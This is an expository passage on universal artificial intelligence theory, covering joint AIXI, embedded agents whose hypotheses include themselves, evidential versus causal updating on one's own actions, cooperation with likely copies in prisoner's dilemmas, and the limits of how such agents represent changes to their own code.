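The most direct way to connect the two sets of beliefs is to apply Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is not among the programs it considers, so none of them produces its history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore asked what the mixture can learn if an adversary picks the actions.

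They tested it on an environment that returns each action as the next observation. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are, because the copying environment has a fixed initial weight and its predictions are always correct. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture's confidence that the next observation will match the action drops below a fixed level, say 0.9, infinitely often. After 50 such drops, the probability it has given to the observations so far is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and this probability goes to zero as the drops continue. In the joint mixture, a program gains weight by predicting actions well, even if it predicts observations badly.

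This failure is narrower than the one critics of AIXI had in mind. No program can compute the harmful sequence of actions, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose it. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, and their theorems don't cover an agent that damages its own hardware. The failure also depends on the probability missing from the universal mixture. If we rescale the mixture at every step so that its predictions add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment that never stops, whatever actions are taken. Whether this result extends to random environments is an open problem, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

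### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues also use one mixture for actions and observations, but they give the agent a set of hypotheses that can contain the agent itself. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe λ, gives the probability λ(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h, and the probability λ(o | h a) that observation o follows. A universe therefore describes both a policy and an environment, which may contain other agents.

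Let ρ be the weighted mixture of all the universes. The agent updates the weights twice on each step, once after its action and once after its observation:

w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h a o) = w(λ | h a) · λ(o | h a) / ρ(o | h a)

AIXI makes only the second kind of update. The first lets an agent learn about the world from its own actions. Suppose a factory robot doesn't know which of two programs its manufacturer installed in all the robots. The careful program slows down at a blind corner with probability 0.9, and the hasty one with probability 0.2. If the two programs are equally likely, the robot expects an oncoming robot to slow down with probability 0.55. If it notices that it has slowed down itself, the probability of the careful program rises to 0.82, and it expects the other robot to slow down with probability 0.77. If it notices that it hasn't slowed down,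 it expects the other robot to do so with probability 0.28. Self-AIXI would predict 0.55 in either case.

Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of connection structural similarity. They measure it by dividing the joint weight of a policy and an environment by the product of their separate weights, then taking the base-2 logarithm. In the factory, a careful robot among careful robots has a weight of 1/2. If the beliefs were independent, the weight would be 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, so the structural similarity is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If no universe has any structural similarity, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

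Meulemans and colleagues expect such connections to be common, because agents may share a designer or genes, or may independently find the same solution to a problem. A mixture that favours short programs also gives more initial weight to universes with these connections. If a robot's software takes 100 bits to describe, two copies take little more than 100 bits, while two unrelated programs of that length take 200. The total expected prediction error in a universe is at most −log₂ of its initial weight, so this limit is about 100 bits lower for a universe with two copies than for one with two unrelated programs.

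However, these are only upper limits, and strongly connected beliefs sometimes predict no better than independent ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that connected beliefs do at least as well on average. But the average uses the agent's own initial weights, so it is reassuring only if those weights are roughly right.

The agent chooses its actions by finding the policy with the highest value when ρ(o | h a) supplies the observations. This is AIMU's formula with ρ in place of the true environment. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting policy an embedded best response. It requires ρ to give every possible history a positive probability, because otherwise the agent could not predict what would follow an action it was certain not to take. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

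A second version of the agent plans only k steps ahead and, like Self-AIXI, uses ρ to predict its own later actions. Once ρ has learned to predict actions chosen by planning k steps ahead, planning k steps and then relying on those predictions amounts to planning about 2k steps ahead. Under further assumptions, this agent also converges to full planning.

If ρ gives the true universe a positive weight, the agent's predictions of its own actions, its observations and other agents all converge to the true probabilities. This condition is harder to satisfy for this agent than for an ordinary learner because the true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's initial weights. Any change to the weights therefore changes the universe they have to include. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the condition in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to universes, and they introduce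 the reflective universal inductor, which makes predictions about programs that themselves query the inductor.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a likely copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets 2 more by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

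Now suppose an agent believes that the other player will match its action with probability p, whichever action it takes. Cooperating is worth 3p, since a mismatch gives it nothing. Defecting is worth 1 · p + 5 · (1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if

3p > 5 − 4p

which simplifies to p > 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
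| 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The agent doesn't need to think that the other player is probably a copy. Suppose the other player is a copy with probability c and otherwise cooperates half the time. Then p = c + (1 − c)/2, which exceeds 5/7 when c exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* analyzes a repeated game in which two identical agents have to discover that they are identical. The payoffs are 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it doesn't cooperate out of fear of retaliation. At the start, it assigns probability α to the other player being a copy and 1 − α to the other player having an independently chosen policy. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the probability that the other player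 is a copy is above 1/2.

Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let mₖ be the initial probability that a randomly chosen policy would have defected on all of them. If the other player is a copy, one policy explains both players' actions. If not, two separate policies must both have produced k defections, which is less likely by a factor of mₖ. The probability of a copy is therefore

c = α / (α + (1 − α) mₖ)

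For example, let α be 0.1. Suppose 5% of policies always defect, and each round half of the others that are still defecting stop defecting. Then c starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.504 after each of the first four rounds. Both agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth round on. With α = 0.04, c would never get above 0.46, because too many independent policies also defect forever, and the agents would never cooperate.

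Cooperation therefore depends on an initial belief that the designer supplies. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because universes with identical agents have shorter descriptions.

### Equilibria for agents that may be alike

The Nash equilibrium assumes that one player can change its action while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that don't assume this.

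In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens. Suppose two agents each assign probability 0.99 to both cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. If an agent considers defecting, it expects the other to defect too, so it cooperates. As the 0.01 shrinks to zero, the agents' beliefs come to match what they see, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents get arbitrarily close to some subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games if each agent's mixture includes the true universe.

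That theorem does not predict cooperation, since mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The definition also allows agents to be wrong about actions they never take. Two unrelated programs could each believe that the other would match a defection. Both would then cooperate, and neither would discover that it could have got the higher payoff by defecting.

The second concept, the embedded equilibrium, replaces private beliefs about untried actions with a shared description of which universes are possible. If a designer requires both players to run the same program, no possible universe has one player defecting and the other cooperating. An agent that considers defecting then compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the players' programs are unrelated, the other player's action stays fixed and the usual Nash reasoning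 applies. The description comes from outside the game, such as from a designer or evolution, and the definition assumes that every agent knows it. The definition therefore relies on this outside description to specify what would happen if agents took actions they never take.

Outside repeated games, agents may have different observations and may not know the rewards in advance. In this setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence only to a weaker, subjective type of equilibrium. For instance, an agent may wrongly believe that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous, and so never test that belief.

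### Is an agent's own action evidence?

These results all depend on the agent updating its beliefs after its own actions. Ortega (2026) argues in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* that it should not. His hypotheses are also programs that generate both actions and observations, but only observations change the hypotheses' weights. He treats the agent's actions as interventions, meaning that the agent sets them from outside the process the hypothesis describes.

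He compares two programs that make identical predictions about the world but different predictions about what the agent will do. When the agent acts, updating on the action would favour the program that predicted it better, although the agent has learned nothing about the world. Suppose one program expects the agent to go left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and both start with equal weight. If the agent chooses its actions by sampling from its own predictions, as Ortega's does, it first goes left with probability 0.5. If it does go left, updating on that action would raise the probability of going left again to 0.82, even though the first choice was random.

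In this case, the update can't mislead an agent that computes an embedded best response, because both programs predict the same observations. The danger is greater when the programs also predict different observations. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The agent has learned from records of people who could see the treasure and who picked the correct door 90% of the time. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it gives a 0.9 probability to the treasure being behind whichever door it considers choosing. But it can't see the treasure, so its real chance of picking the correct door is 0.5. Ortega warns that models trained on sequences of actions and observations can become falsely certain in this way.

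Ortega's rule also removes the reason to cooperate with a copy. If the agent doesn't treat its action as evidence of what the copy will do, it expects the copy to cooperate with the same probability y whatever it does itself. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected reward of 3y and defecting has 1 + 4y, so an agent that maximizes reward always defects. Ortega's own agent doesn't maximize reward, and might cooperate if it had seen others cooperate in similar games.

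Meulemans and colleagues, whose embedded agents Ortega does not discuss, had already considered the causal rule. They rejected it because the evidential rule makes new kinds of cooperation possible and fits current AI models, which estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that the evidential rule produces accurate beliefs.

Their convergence theorem is a better reply. If the treasure game repeats with a new random location each time, the agent will find the treasure about half the time. After 10 successes in 20 attempts, the weight of a universe where its choices are unrelated to the treasure's location has grown by a factor of about 27,000 relative to that of a universe where they are right 90% of the time. The false confidence disappears, as long as the agent's mixture includes the first universe. But this doesn't help with a single choice that the agent can't repeat.

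The treasure and the copy also differ in what produces the correlation. The people in the records chose well because they could see the treasure, so the correlation doesn't hold for an agent that can't see it. Two copies act alike because they use the same decision procedure, and this remains true while they are deciding. The evidential rule works well for the copies but fails with the treasure if the agent's hypotheses don't distinguish the two cases. The causal rule handles the treasure correctly but leaves two reward-maximizing copies with a reward of 1 each instead of 3. A defender of the causal rule would answer that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so cooperating only gives up reward. Philosophers have argued over this for decades, and the mathematics of universal agents doesn't settle it.

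Wyeth and Hutter describe in passing a mixture with the same kind of update as Ortega's. Its hypotheses predict actions as well as observations, but only observations change their weights. For any sequence of actions, the mixture gives the observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them. It therefore learns the copying environment in which joint AIXI can fail.

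Ortega's rule also has a drawback. If an agent's actions are never evidence, it can't learn from them how it ought to behave, and hypotheses that predict the same observations may still imply different actions. Ortega therefore lets the world demonstrate some of the actions. For example, in a long series of questions, a hidden coin flip decides whether the world shows the answer or the agent has to supply it. The agent can't tell which will happen, so it has to prepare the same answer in both cases, and what it learns from the world's answers carries over to its own.

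Ortega proves that the agent then makes only a limited number of mistakes. If each question has one correct answer, the agent answers a fraction f of them, and the program for the world has an initial weight w, the expected number of wrong answers is at most

f / (1 − f) · (−ln w)

With w = 2^−100, this is about 69 if the agent answers half the questions and about 624 if it answers 90% of them. The guarantee fails if the agent can tell in advance when it will have to answer, or if the world tends to show only certain kinds of answers. It also covers only imitation, and Ortega does not claim that his agent gets the most reward or is safe.

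### What these agents still cannot represent

Self-prediction gives an agent a limited way to anticipate changes to its own program. Suppose a technician is about to install software that makes a robot idle forever. If the robot uses ρ to predict its later actions, it can foresee that it will idle and account for the reward it will lose. An agent that computes an embedded best response can't do this, because it assumes it will choose well at every later step. In this respect it resembles the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, which expected to keep playing good chess after changing its goal.

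Even the first agent has no symbol for its code. A universe generates only actions and observations, so new software appears in it only as a change in behaviour. The convergence theorems for these agents also assume that the agent takes the action it selects on every step. If the technician replaced its program, the new program would select its later actions, and the theorems would no longer apply.

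The framework handles deletion and copying in a similarly limited way. A universe can contain an exact copy of the agent as another player, but the value function still follows one history and counts one agent's rewards. The framework has no equivalent of Orseau's slots, where one agent can become two or none, and it can represent death only as missing probability.

None of these models accounts for the resources an agent's computation would use. Self-AIXI avoids AIXI's search through all plans, but it must still evaluate its next actions with mixtures that no program can compute exactly. The environment does not change while an agent consults a reflective oracle. A program can approximate the oracle, but there is no known bound on how long it must run before its guesses are good enough to act on.

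Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main weakness of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. Orseau and Ring's space-time definition does count every step of computation against the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the definition is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the world.
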